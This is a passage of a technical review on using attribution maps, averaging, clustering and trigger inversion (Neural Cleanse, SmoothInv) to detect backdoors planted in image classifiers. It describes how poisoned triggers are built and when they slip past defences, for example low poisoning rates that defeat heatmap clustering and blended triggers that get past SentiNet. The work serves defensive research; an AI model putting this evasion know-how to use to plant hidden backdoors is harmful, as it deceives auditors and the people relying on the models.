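In 2023, Casper and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library, to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same planted backdoors. For each of 100 images with a 64-pixel patch, they scored the map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, instead of drawing rectangles. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses only the image and not the network.

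Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though five others, including the raw gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion may not do as well on other triggers, because it is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features. They did not test SmoothGrad.

Maps with less pixel-level noise get higher correlation scores. The patch covers 8 per cent of the image. Suppose a method scores the patch's pixels higher than the rest by an average of one standard deviation of the noise. The correlation is then 0.26. Averaging the same map over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels raises the correlation to 0.74 if the noise is independent between pixels, although it adds no information about the network. Occlusion pools over whole windows, which may explain part of its lead. The gain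 depends on the patch being much larger than the blocks. Averaging over 16-pixel blocks would blur a 3-pixel trigger into its surroundings.

Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which average gradients along a path or over random references, did not beat the edge detector on average. The averaging may not be the cause, because Captum's raw gradient method takes the absolute value of each score by default, while these two methods keep the sign. If half of the trigger's pixels have large positive scores and half have large negative ones, the signed map can have no correlation with the mask even though it picks out the trigger perfectly.

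The edge detector did well because a pasted patch usually has strong edges. Many attribution maps also resemble edge maps, whatever the model has learned. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this by training networks on pictures of cats and dogs in which a watermark predicted the class, appeared but was uninformative, or was absent. The scores from five attribution methods had distributions much like those of the raw images and of a simple edge filter. A map may therefore highlight a sticker because of its contrast rather than its effect on the label. To distinguish these cases, researchers also need maps from a network that ignores the sticker.

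### Replacing the pixels with the highest scores

The most relevant test of SmoothGrad is the BackX benchmark. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, start from four requirements. A test should leave the model unchanged, use images close to its training data, have a right answer that researchers can verify, and use a score that responds to changes in the map. Ordinary deletion tests break the second requirement because images full of blanked-out pixels are unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the network on such images solves that problem but changes the model, which breaks the first requirement.

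Yang and colleagues criticise the 2020 test on the last two points. They argue that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the prediction, and that comparing a marked region with the trigger's region is not sensitive enough. Yang and colleagues give their own benchmark 3.5 out of 4, taking off half a point because mixing triggered and clean pixels still produces slightly unusual images.

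BackX ranks the pixels of a triggered image by their scores for the attacker's label and replaces the highest-scoring k per cent with the same pixels from the clean photograph. The attack success rate is the share of images that still get the attacker's label, so lower is better. A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that fall within the top k per cent. Because only the ranking matters, BackX does not need to blur the map or draw a rectangle.

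Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, German road signs and ImageNet. Their visible trigger was a watermark blended into the image at 50 per cent strength. They ran SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image at a noise level of 15 per cent, in the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. SmoothGrad and AGI, which accumulates gradients along paths from adversarially altered images, located the trigger best, though AGI's results were less stable. The raw gradient's performance changed with the network's architecture, while most of the other methods performed similarly across architectures.

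So smoothing at the usual noise level doesn't necessarily hide a backdoor. This result is harder to extend to other kinds of averaging. IG-Uniform averages integrated gradients over ten random references, but Yang and colleagues report no particular advantage for it. As a group, the integrated-gradients methods were the most consistent across datasets and did best on the road signs. Grad-CAM generally did worse on visible triggers, but multiplying its map by a fine-grained gradient map improved it considerably.

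SmoothGrad may have succeeded partly because the backdoor survived the noise. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) measured how steady a network's predictions were on noisy images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The predictions stayed the same regardless of the noise around images with a working trigger, but were much less steady around images without one. Where predictions are this steady, the network's output may also be nearly flat, which would make its gradients small.

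BackX scores the ranking of pixels, so small gradients matter less. If the trigger's small gradient recurs in every noisy copy of the input, averaging can lift the trigger's pixels to the top of the ranking. A person might see nothing unusual in the same map if a few stray pixels had much larger scores.

Methods based on a plain gradient located the trigger better on all three datasets when Yang and colleagues used the absolute values of the scores. A dark trigger pixel can have a large negative slope, because brightening it would weaken the backdoor, and a signed ranking would put that pixel last. Yang and colleagues took absolute values only after averaging the noisy copies, so positive and negative slopes from different copies could still cancel.

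More visible triggers were no easier to locate, and at full strength they were sometimes harder to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without much fine adjustment of its weights. Saturation could also explain this, since a strong trigger may push the output far past the point where the backdoor switches on.

Varying the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the training data had only a limited effect on trigger recall. This is some evidence against the worry that noise would easily switch off backdoors learned from few examples. However, the lowest rate is still three times the one that Casper and colleagues used. On the road signs, the backdoor planted at 0.1 per cent worked only 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99.7 per cent at the higher rates.

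Yang and colleagues also tested ISSBA, an attack whose invisible trigger differs from image to image. Gradient and integrated-gradients methods did very well on CIFAR-10 and the road signs, and Grad-CAM was competitive. However, ISSBA was left out of the ImageNet tests because replacing randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable the trigger there. If the trigger was also fragile on the smaller images, the low attack success rates partly reflect that fragility and are weaker evidence that the maps were good. Yang and colleagues also don't report how often the trigger survived SmoothGrad's noise.

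BackX concludes that invisible triggers are not necessarily harder to defend against. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), is less hopeful about defences that use attribution maps. It describes SentiNet, which cuts out the highest-scoring region of an image and pastes it onto other images to see whether their labels change too. Blended triggers and triggers made for a single image often get past such defences because there is no compact patch to move. The two conclusions are compatible because BackX repairs each image using its clean version, which a defender usually does not have.

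### Spurious signals that nobody mentioned

In all of these tests, the researchers knew that a trigger was present. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used shortcuts rather than backdoors. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, so that the network could use this signal to predict the correct label. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or identified breeds of dog.

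To confirm that a network relied on a signal, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal. They then used SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures look, to make three comparisons:

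- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. Higher is better.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. A high score means that the spurious network's map would not alert anyone.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high score means that the normal network also appears to rely on it.

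A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the spurious network. Each cell in the table gives the score for the raw gradient, followed by the score for SmoothGrad, which again used 50 copies and a noise level of 15 per cent.

| Signal and measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
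| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.41 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.30 |

Smoothing made little difference. Its largest gain on a known tag was 0.05, for the dogs, and the false-alarm score rose by the same amount. Neither SmoothGrad nor the raw gradient found the blurred background. SmoothGrad's noise may have disturbed the blur by adding fine detail back to it, but the raw gradient, which adds no noise, did about as badly.

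The fourth row shows that a good match can be misleading. On the dog pictures, the raw gradient map of a network that ignored the tag matched the ideal map better (0.76) than the map of a network that relied on it (0.71). With SmoothGrad, the network that relied on the tag had the better match (0.76 versus 0.73), but the gap is within the margin of error. On the knees, the gap was in the right direction with both methods, but smoothing shrank it from 0.09 to 0.01. A tag has sharp letters on a plain background, so these maps probably highlight it because of its contrast, as the edge detector did.

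Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant examined a dog-breed classifier and rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend it for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, while others saw scores for human-chosen concepts, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

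None of the explanations led people who hadn't been told about the signals to reject a spurious model. Their median rating was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, so explanations made them more doubtful but left them undecided. Among people who had been told about the signals, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3, and only the concept scores led them to reject the model, with a median of 2. The study had no group that saw raw gradient maps, so it can't show whether smoothing helped or hindered.

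### What a trained classifier can find in a map

Later in 2022, a reply titled *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) challenged the measures behind these conclusions. It replaces the human reader with a machine-learning classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network relies on a spurious signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, with 50 per cent equivalent to guessing.

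Cardozo and colleagues used a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the signal. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on dSprites and 99 to 100 per cent on 3dshapes.

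It also did well on images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it, with an accuracy of 98 to 100 per cent on 3dshapes and 59 to 69 per cent on dSprites. An attribution map of a clean image can't highlight a trigger that isn't there, but it can still differ in subtler ways from the maps of other networks. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the dependence in these maps.

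They also showed that the earlier measures can give a useless explanation a high score. Heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where perfect maps scored 1.000, and the random maps scored 0.996 on the other two measures. The classifier scored 51 per cent on the random maps, close to guessing. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had estimated the SSIM of two random images at less than 0.001. The formula for SSIM includes small constants that push the result towards 1 when both images have little contrast, so the results may differ because the two teams scaled their maps differently.

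Another weakness of the cause-for-concern scores is that we can't interpret them without knowing how much two normal networks' maps differ. Adebayo and colleagues describe SSIM values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so scores of 0.32 to 0.42 seem to show that the spurious network's maps did look different. But Ye and Farnia found that two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset shared few of their top pixels, so normal networks' maps may also differ a lot. Cardozo and colleagues deal with this by training the classifier on many networks of each kind.

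Auditors can rarely use that solution. The classifier was trained on maps from 70 networks with the same signal it had to detect, while an auditor usually has one suspect network and an unknown trigger. The signals were also present throughout one class, whereas a backdoor planted in one image in 3,000 may leave a fainter trace. The user study's results still stand, since Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the information the classifier used.

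A Boston University team funded by TrojAI, a US government research programme, has since applied the same idea to backdoor detection by comparing attribution maps from clean and backdoored networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that backdoored models give disproportionate importance to the trigger, either in the input or in some internal layer. It warns that the approach may not suit object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the maps.

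### The missing experiment

The most direct way to test when smoothing hides a backdoor is to take one backdoored network, vary only σ, and measure how well the SmoothGrad map locates the trigger. No published study appears to have done this. BackX measured how well the map located the trigger at only one noise level, so its results can't show whether SmoothGrad would have done better with 5 per cent noise or failed with 20 per cent.

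Other studies have varied the noise level in models without a backdoor. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested SmoothGrad with 50 copies at noise levels of 10 and 15 per cent. SmoothGrad's pointing-game score, the share of maps whose highest value falls on the right object, was 0.77 at 10 per cent and 0.79 at 15 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The raw gradient scored 0.56. Scores for locating a trigger could be quite different if the noise switched the backdoor off.

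*SAM* compared maps at noise levels of 10 and 30 per cent with a map of the same image at 20 per cent and found large differences. As σ increased, the maps became noisier for an ordinary ResNet and smoother for an adversarially robust version. The noisier maps are consistent with the blurring identity, which describes the average over an unlimited number of copies. With a fixed number of copies, some random error remains, and it can shrink more slowly than the true average as noise increases.

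*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) varied the noise level σ on backdoored networks, testing 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It aimed to reconstruct a picture of the trigger, and larger noise levels generally gave clearer pictures. The comparison was visual, and a picture that sets off a backdoor does not show where the trigger was in a given photograph.

Recent work also uses planted backdoors, but for other questions. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps that shift from a road sign or a fish to the area around a trigger, then back after a defence cleans the image. It presents these maps as illustrations and doesn't score how well they locate the trigger. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 with 3-by-3-pixel triggers to test whether methods that trace a prediction to its training examples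 could find the poisoned examples.

BackX already provides most of what the missing experiment needs. Researchers could rerun SmoothGrad on the BackX networks at noise levels from zero to 30 per cent, recording the trigger recall and the share of noisy copies that the network still classifies with the attacker's label. If a network adds up evidence across a large trigger, recall should improve with some noise and then decline slowly. If instead every part of the trigger has to pass its own threshold, recall should peak at a low noise level and fall sharply well before 15 per cent. Small triggers and poisoning rates near one image in 3,000 would be the most informative cases, because existing tests cover them least.

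## Averaging explanations across many inputs

The tests on planted backdoors scored each attribution map separately, but in a mixed-data audit, the auditor will usually look at a summary of many maps.

For tabular data, the usual summary is the mean absolute attribution, which is the average size of a feature's score over the dataset, ignoring its sign. A class-average map averages the scores pixel by pixel over all images with the same label. A partial dependence plot averages the model's outputs instead of attribution scores. It sets one feature to a chosen value in every row, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the outputs. Repeating this for many values gives a curve.

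### How a rare trigger gets diluted

Suppose a share π of the inputs is triggered. The trigger's pixels score A in those inputs, and the same pixels score a in clean ones. The average is then

(1 − π) × a + π × A

so the trigger contributes π times its own score. If one input in 3,000 is triggered and the trigger scores 100 times as much as usual, it adds about 0.03 of the usual score. Ordinary differences between pixels are far larger than that.

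The average also doesn't distinguish a rare, large effect from a common, small one. A feature that scores 100 on one input in 3,000 and zero on the rest has about the same mean as a feature that scores 0.03 on all of them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which computes SHAP values for models built from decision trees, recommends plotting a dot for every input instead. In its model of mortality risk, many medical test values had long tails of dots, showing that features with low average importance mattered a great deal for a few people.

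The paper also simulated a fault in a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, by swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed noticeably when the swap began.

An auditor can reduce the dilution by averaging within each label, because the poisoned images usually share one false label. With C classes of equal size, their share rises from π of the whole dataset to about Cπ/(1 + Cπ) of the class with that label. If one image in 3,000 is poisoned, the share within the class is about 25 per cent for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but only 1.4 per cent for the 43 classes of German road signs and 0.3 per cent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A trigger that scores 100 times the usual amount would then add 25, 1.4 and 0.3 times the usual score, respectively,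 to the class-average map.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a shortcut common enough to remain visible after this kind of averaging. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark, had a copyright tag near the bottom edge. An older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, had learned to rely on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture. The classifier's average map for horses had high scores along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. Because π was about 0.2 and the tag was always in much the same place, the average kept about a fifth of the tag's score.

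### Triggers that move and effects that cancel

A trigger that changes position is much harder to see in an average. If a 20-by-20-pixel trigger lands at a random place in a 224-by-224-pixel image, it covers any given pixel well inside the image in only about 1 per cent of the triggered images. In the ImageNet example, averaging reduces the trigger's contribution from 25 times the usual score to about 0.24 times, and spreads it over nearly the whole picture.

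Attribution scores with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged across images, as they do across noisy copies of one image. Averaging absolute values prevents this but, as with SmoothGrad, keeps the grainy noise in the map.

Statisticians have studied the same kind of cancellation in partial dependence plots. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 observations from this formula:

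Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket equals 1 when X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each X is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Moving X₂ from −1 to 1 lowers Y by 10 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 10 when X₃ is positive. Each case covers half the observations, so the average effect is zero. The partial dependence plot of a model fitted to these data was almost flat for X₂, even though X₂ contributes to nearly all the variation in Y.

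Goldstein and colleagues' remedy is to draw a separate curve for each observation, in what they call an individual conditional expectation plot. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the simulation, the curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

A similar pattern appeared in data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat. For individual patients, however, the model predicted that switching treatment would change their score on a standard depression scale by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost 20 per cent of the observed range. It generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. These effects may not hold for real patients, but they still matter to an auditor, who is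 examining the model.

Partial dependence plots put the chosen value into every input, so they can show some rare triggers undiluted. If a single feature value is the trigger and adds 10 to any output, the curve jumps by 10 at that value, even if only one row of the data contains it. The plot misses the trigger if nobody tries that value. It also dilutes a trigger that depends on something else in the input. If the backdoor also needs a second feature to have a value found in one row in 3,000, the jump in the plot shrinks to about 0.003, and only one individual curve in 3,000 jumps at all.

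Mean absolute SHAP can miss a feature even when its effect isn't rare. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose output depends on a feature that has a SHAP value of zero on every input in the data. This can happen because SHAP mixes values from different rows and runs the model on combinations that never occur. The model's outputs on those combinations can offset the feature's real effect.

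This can happen with just two yes/no features. Suppose both are off in half of the data's rows and both are on in the rest. The model outputs 0 when both are off, 10 when both are on, 5 when only feature A is on and 15 when only feature B is on. Switching A always changes the output by 5, yet A's SHAP value is zero in every row.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on every combination that shuffling can produce, the feature has no effect on any of those combinations. In the example with two features, shuffling raises the mean absolute SHAP value of feature A from 0 to 1.25. Shuffling can even assemble a trigger that no row contains, but it rarely will. If the trigger consists of three values that each occur in one row in 100, about one shuffled row in a million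 will contain it.

### When averaging brings a trigger out

Partial dependence plots can show the effect of a rare trigger because they average the model's output after giving every input the chosen value. The next table applies this idea to a backdoor that changes the output by 10 and fires in one image in 3,000. It compares the backdoor's average effect on the original images with its average effect when the trigger is added to all of them.

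| What the trigger does | Images as they are | Trigger added to every image |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the output on any image | 0.003 | 10 |
| Raises the output only on wallets, which are one image in 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Raises the output on half of the images and lowers it on the rest | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the model's behaviour on mostly clean data therefore hides a universal trigger, while averaging the model's sensitivity to the trigger preserves it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that sensitivity by adding the trigger to every image, but the gradient is a partial substitute. Even in a clean photograph of a harvester, the derivative of the "tench" score can be large with respect to the pixels where the yellow square would go.

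Suppose each image's gradient map is the sum of a part that all images share and a part that varies independently between images. Averaging 128 maps keeps the shared part and shrinks the varying part about elevenfold. This helps reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor gives clean images some gradient towards the trigger. The earlier toy trigger gives them no such gradient, because each of its values has to pass a threshold.

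Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) searched for such a shared part using only clean images. They computed gradient maps of several images for every possible label, discarding negative signals on the way back through the network. They expected the maps for the attacker's label to have a small total score, change smoothly between neighbouring pixels, and highlight the same pixels from one image to the next. Their method, NeuronInspect, combines measures of these three features into one number per label and flags a label if its number is below the median by more than twice the typical deviation.

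Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on road-sign networks with 1 per cent poisoned data. They tried 20 combinations of trigger pattern, corner and size, with triggers 6 to 14 pixels wide. NeuronInspect found the attacker's label in all 20, with deviations of 3.0 to 4.0 times the typical one, compared with 1.3 for a clean network. In an experiment that used the measures separately, only the agreement between maps of different images identified the attacker's label, and it also flagged two labels that the attacker had not targeted.

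Huang and colleagues report only one clean network for each of their two datasets, so we can't estimate how often the method raises false alarms. The clean MNIST network scored 1.77, close to the threshold of 2. Their printed formula for agreement works properly only for two images, because it combines the highlighted pixels by "exclusive or". With three images, it counts a pixel highlighted in all three as a disagreement, but not a pixel highlighted in only two.

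*Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) averages gradients to build a picture of what a network associates with a label. The procedure starts from a black picture. At each step it draws 128 images, subtracts the current picture from each and averages the gradients of the classification error for the chosen label. It then adjusts the picture along a running average of these gradients, or in the opposite direction if that favours the label more, and limits the picture's overall size. After 650 steps, a refinement stage suppresses parts of the picture that the network's internal layers barely respond to. A trigger that works on every image pushes each step in a similar direction, and averaging gives little weight to changes that help on only one image.

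Akhtar and Jalwana applied the procedure to three backdoored VGG-16 networks. The pictures for the attacker's label contained recognisable traces of the trigger, such as a Nike logo in the picture for "castle". Averaging over inputs can therefore reveal a trigger, but the experiment doesn't show how reliably, because Akhtar and Jalwana already knew the triggers, judged the pictures by eye and gave no detection rate. They also did not test invisible triggers. An auditor who did not know the trigger might mistake it for part of the castle. Each picture took about 19 minutes, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take about 13 days on the same hardware.

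### Grouping similar maps

Clustering sorts the maps into groups of similar ones, so the auditor can summarise each group separately. If the triggered inputs form their own group, π is close to 1 within that group and the average no longer dilutes the trigger.

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a map for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the parts of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share.
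2. Shrink every map to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero, and weakly connected groups produce values close to zero.
4. Look for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues. A jump after the fourth, for example, suggests four groups, which a person then inspects.

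For the classifier that relied on the copyright tag, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two formed because of the tag, one from portrait-format photographs and one from landscape-format photographs.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes. A neural network was using the borders of aeroplane pictures, where the software had repeated the edge pixels to make the pictures square. Those borders were mostly plain blue sky. Other ways of making the pictures square lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", which confirmed the finding.

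SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it may split maps of a moving trigger among many small groups, as the two groups for a single tag suggest. Very small groups are also hard to separate. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked each map to its log n nearest neighbours, about eight for 3,000 maps. A group of eight or fewer must therefore have links to maps outside it, and a single triggered image can't form a group.

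Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, adapted the idea to planted backdoors. To deal with the problem of position, they compared maps using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how the high-scoring pixels are arranged relative to one another and does not change when the whole pattern is moved or rotated. They then split the maps of a suspicious class into two clusters, hoping that one would contain the poisoned images.

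In the main test, a 3-by-3-pixel sticker near the centre made the network classify a 50 km/h speed limit sign as an 80 km/h one. The table compares clustering attribution maps with the method from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), which clusters a network's internal activations.

| Poisoned share of the class | Heatmap clustering: poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged | Activation clustering: poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
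|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.1% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

The backdoor worked every time in all five cases, including the one where both methods failed. At the lowest poisoning rate, 46 per cent of clean images were flagged, which suggests that the methods had split the clean images roughly in half. The low share of poisoned images can explain this. Ordinary two-way clustering divides the maps so as to reduce the average squared distance between each map and the centre of its cluster. If a share π of the maps is poisoned and their centre is a distance D from the centre of the rest, separating them reduces that average by π(1 − π)D². This reduction shrinks with π, and when π is small enough, dividing the clean maps reduces the average more.

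Schulth and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which class is suspicious. If one image in 3,000 were poisoned, poisoned images would make up about 25 per cent of an ImageNet class, well within the range where their method worked. For the road signs, they would make up about 1.4 per cent of an average class, below the level at which the method failed.

Later methods group predictions by the internal features they used. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) compares each prediction with the typical member of the most similar group and flags unusual predictions. It flagged a correctly labelled ostrich because the network had relied heavily on features related to blur. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the approach to models that locate or outline objects. It adds up each internal feature's scores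 over all positions before grouping, so a trigger's position should have little effect on the result. The sums don't show where the trigger is, but the auditor can find it in the individual maps.

After clustering, a person still has to decide which groups are suspicious. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) makes this easier by computing an average map for each SpRAy cluster of brain scans. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start from a few suspicious examples and find a direction in the network's internal activations that distinguishes them from other images. They rank the remaining images along that direction, have a person check the highest-ranked ones, and repeat with the corrected labels. An auditor who had found a few triggered images could use this method to look for others.

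Those few examples are hard to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy as a way to label groups of images when some groups were extremely small, and found that it worked poorly with severe imbalance and complex features. The rare images in their tests broke the usual link between the shortcut and the label. A backdoor's rare images are instead the ones that contain the trigger, but the clustering still has to separate a handful of images from a much larger group.

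## Reconstructing a trigger when no triggered input is available

When an audit has only clean inputs, no noise level can make an attribution map show the trigger. The auditor has to use trigger inversion, which means constructing an input that sets off the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

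### Searching for a small change that works on every image

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the standard method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a label y that the attacker might have targeted, and collect a set of clean images.
2. Describe a possible trigger by a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel is replaced, and a pattern p, which replaces it. An image x becomes (1 − m) × x + m × p.
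3. Follow the gradient to adjust m and p until the network gives the changed images the label y, with a penalty on the size of the mask.
4. Repeat the search for every label and check whether one label needs an unusually small mask.

In symbols, step 3 minimises

average of L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), y) + R(m, p)

where the average runs over the clean images, L is small when the network assigns the label y, and R is the penalty. To turn any photograph into an ordinary "tench", the search has to add something like a fish. If "tench" is the attacker's label, a small yellow square is enough. Suppose the typical mask covers 60 pixels, with a typical deviation of 12, and the mask for "tench" covers 18. It is then 3.5 deviations below the median, well past the threshold of 2 that NeuronInspect uses for its own scores.

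A separate search for every label takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by concentrating on labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. In one network, the attacker's label had a larger mask than many other labels until the fifth round of the search, so an auditor who stopped early would have missed it.

Clean networks can also have labels that are easy to reach, because some ordinary features are strong enough to act as triggers. Another TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, rejects a recovered trigger if it relies on the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. According to the TrojAI report, this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent. The performance of trigger inversion depends heavily on such details. In the image-classification round of February 2021, three teams using it had AUROCs of 0.61,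 0.90 and 0.93.

The penalty on size relies on the trigger being small. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that methods with only this kind of constraint fail to detect triggers such as a change of image style, which can alter every pixel.

### Why a steep response is hard to find

A gradient search can move only if the gradient at its starting point is nonzero. The toy function from earlier is flat on either side of its ramp, so a search that starts 0.3 below the ramp has zero gradient and doesn't move, even though crossing the ramp would raise the output by 10.

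Real backdoors usually respond more gently, and according to the TrojAI report, this is why gradient searches work. *Gradient Shaping* (2023) reports that finding a trigger that tolerates very little noise takes more random starting points and smaller steps.

Following the slope can also lead a search to the wrong answer. Faint, noise-like changes to an input can switch its label even in an ordinary network with no backdoor. The search may find one of these adversarial changes before it finds the trigger.

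### SmoothInv

Sun and Kolter address both problems in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method, SmoothInv, blurs the model before searching. It replaces the network's probabilities F with their average over 40 noisy copies of the image:

G(x) = (1/40) × Σₖ F(x + δₖ)

Here δₖ is Gaussian noise. A second version passes each noisy copy through a denoiser before the network sees it.

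SmoothInv then starts from one clean image and searches for a change p that maximizes the probability of the suspected label under G. It takes 400 steps along the gradient and scales p back whenever its overall size exceeds a fixed limit. The method uses no mask and has no penalty to tune.

Without a denoiser, each step moves the picture in the direction of the SmoothGrad map for the suspected label's probability, because that map is the gradient of the blurred model. In effect, the method computes a SmoothGrad map 400 times and updates the picture after each one.

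Adversarial changes that depend on exact pixel values tend to stop working when noise is added, so they have little effect on the blurred classifier. Earlier research found that the gradients of robust classifiers tend to follow visible features of a label. Sun and Kolter reason that a backdoored network has learned the trigger as a feature of the attacker's label, so the gradients should reveal it too.

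This also suggests why a single image can be enough. The standard method uses many images to rule out changes that depend on the quirks of one picture, and the noisy copies probably serve the same purpose. Identifying the attacker's label still takes more images. Sun and Kolter run the search for each label and test whether the change also works on other clean images. In the four networks they studied, only the change found for the attacker's label did.

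The table shows how often the recovered change produced the attacker's label, averaged over ten starting images. The search was given the correct label in advance.

| Percentage of images given the attacker's label | Polygon, 1,126 pixels | Square, 900 pixels | Pattern, 9 pixels | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own trigger | 100 | 54 | 99 | 80 |
| Neural Cleanse with one image | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
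| Same search as SmoothInv, without noise | 36 | 54 | 84 | 85 |
| SmoothInv with denoiser | 72 | 83 | 92 | 94 |
| SmoothInv without denoiser | 88 | 88 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Smoothing helped most with the two large triggers. For the two tiny ones, the search without noise already worked about 85 per cent of the time. The comparison also favours SmoothInv somewhat, because for each starting image Sun and Kolter kept its best result from eight combinations of noise level and size limit.

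The search can achieve a high success rate without recovering the trigger itself. For the square and the single pixel, SmoothInv's change worked more often than the attacker's own trigger. The single-pixel trigger changes an image by about 1 on the scale used for the size limit, while the search could make changes of 5 or 10. Still, the resulting images contained clues to the trigger. For both tiny triggers, SmoothInv placed a high-contrast pattern in the top left corner, where the trigger belonged. For the polygon, it produced a green patch on the foreground object, which matched the trigger's colour and position.

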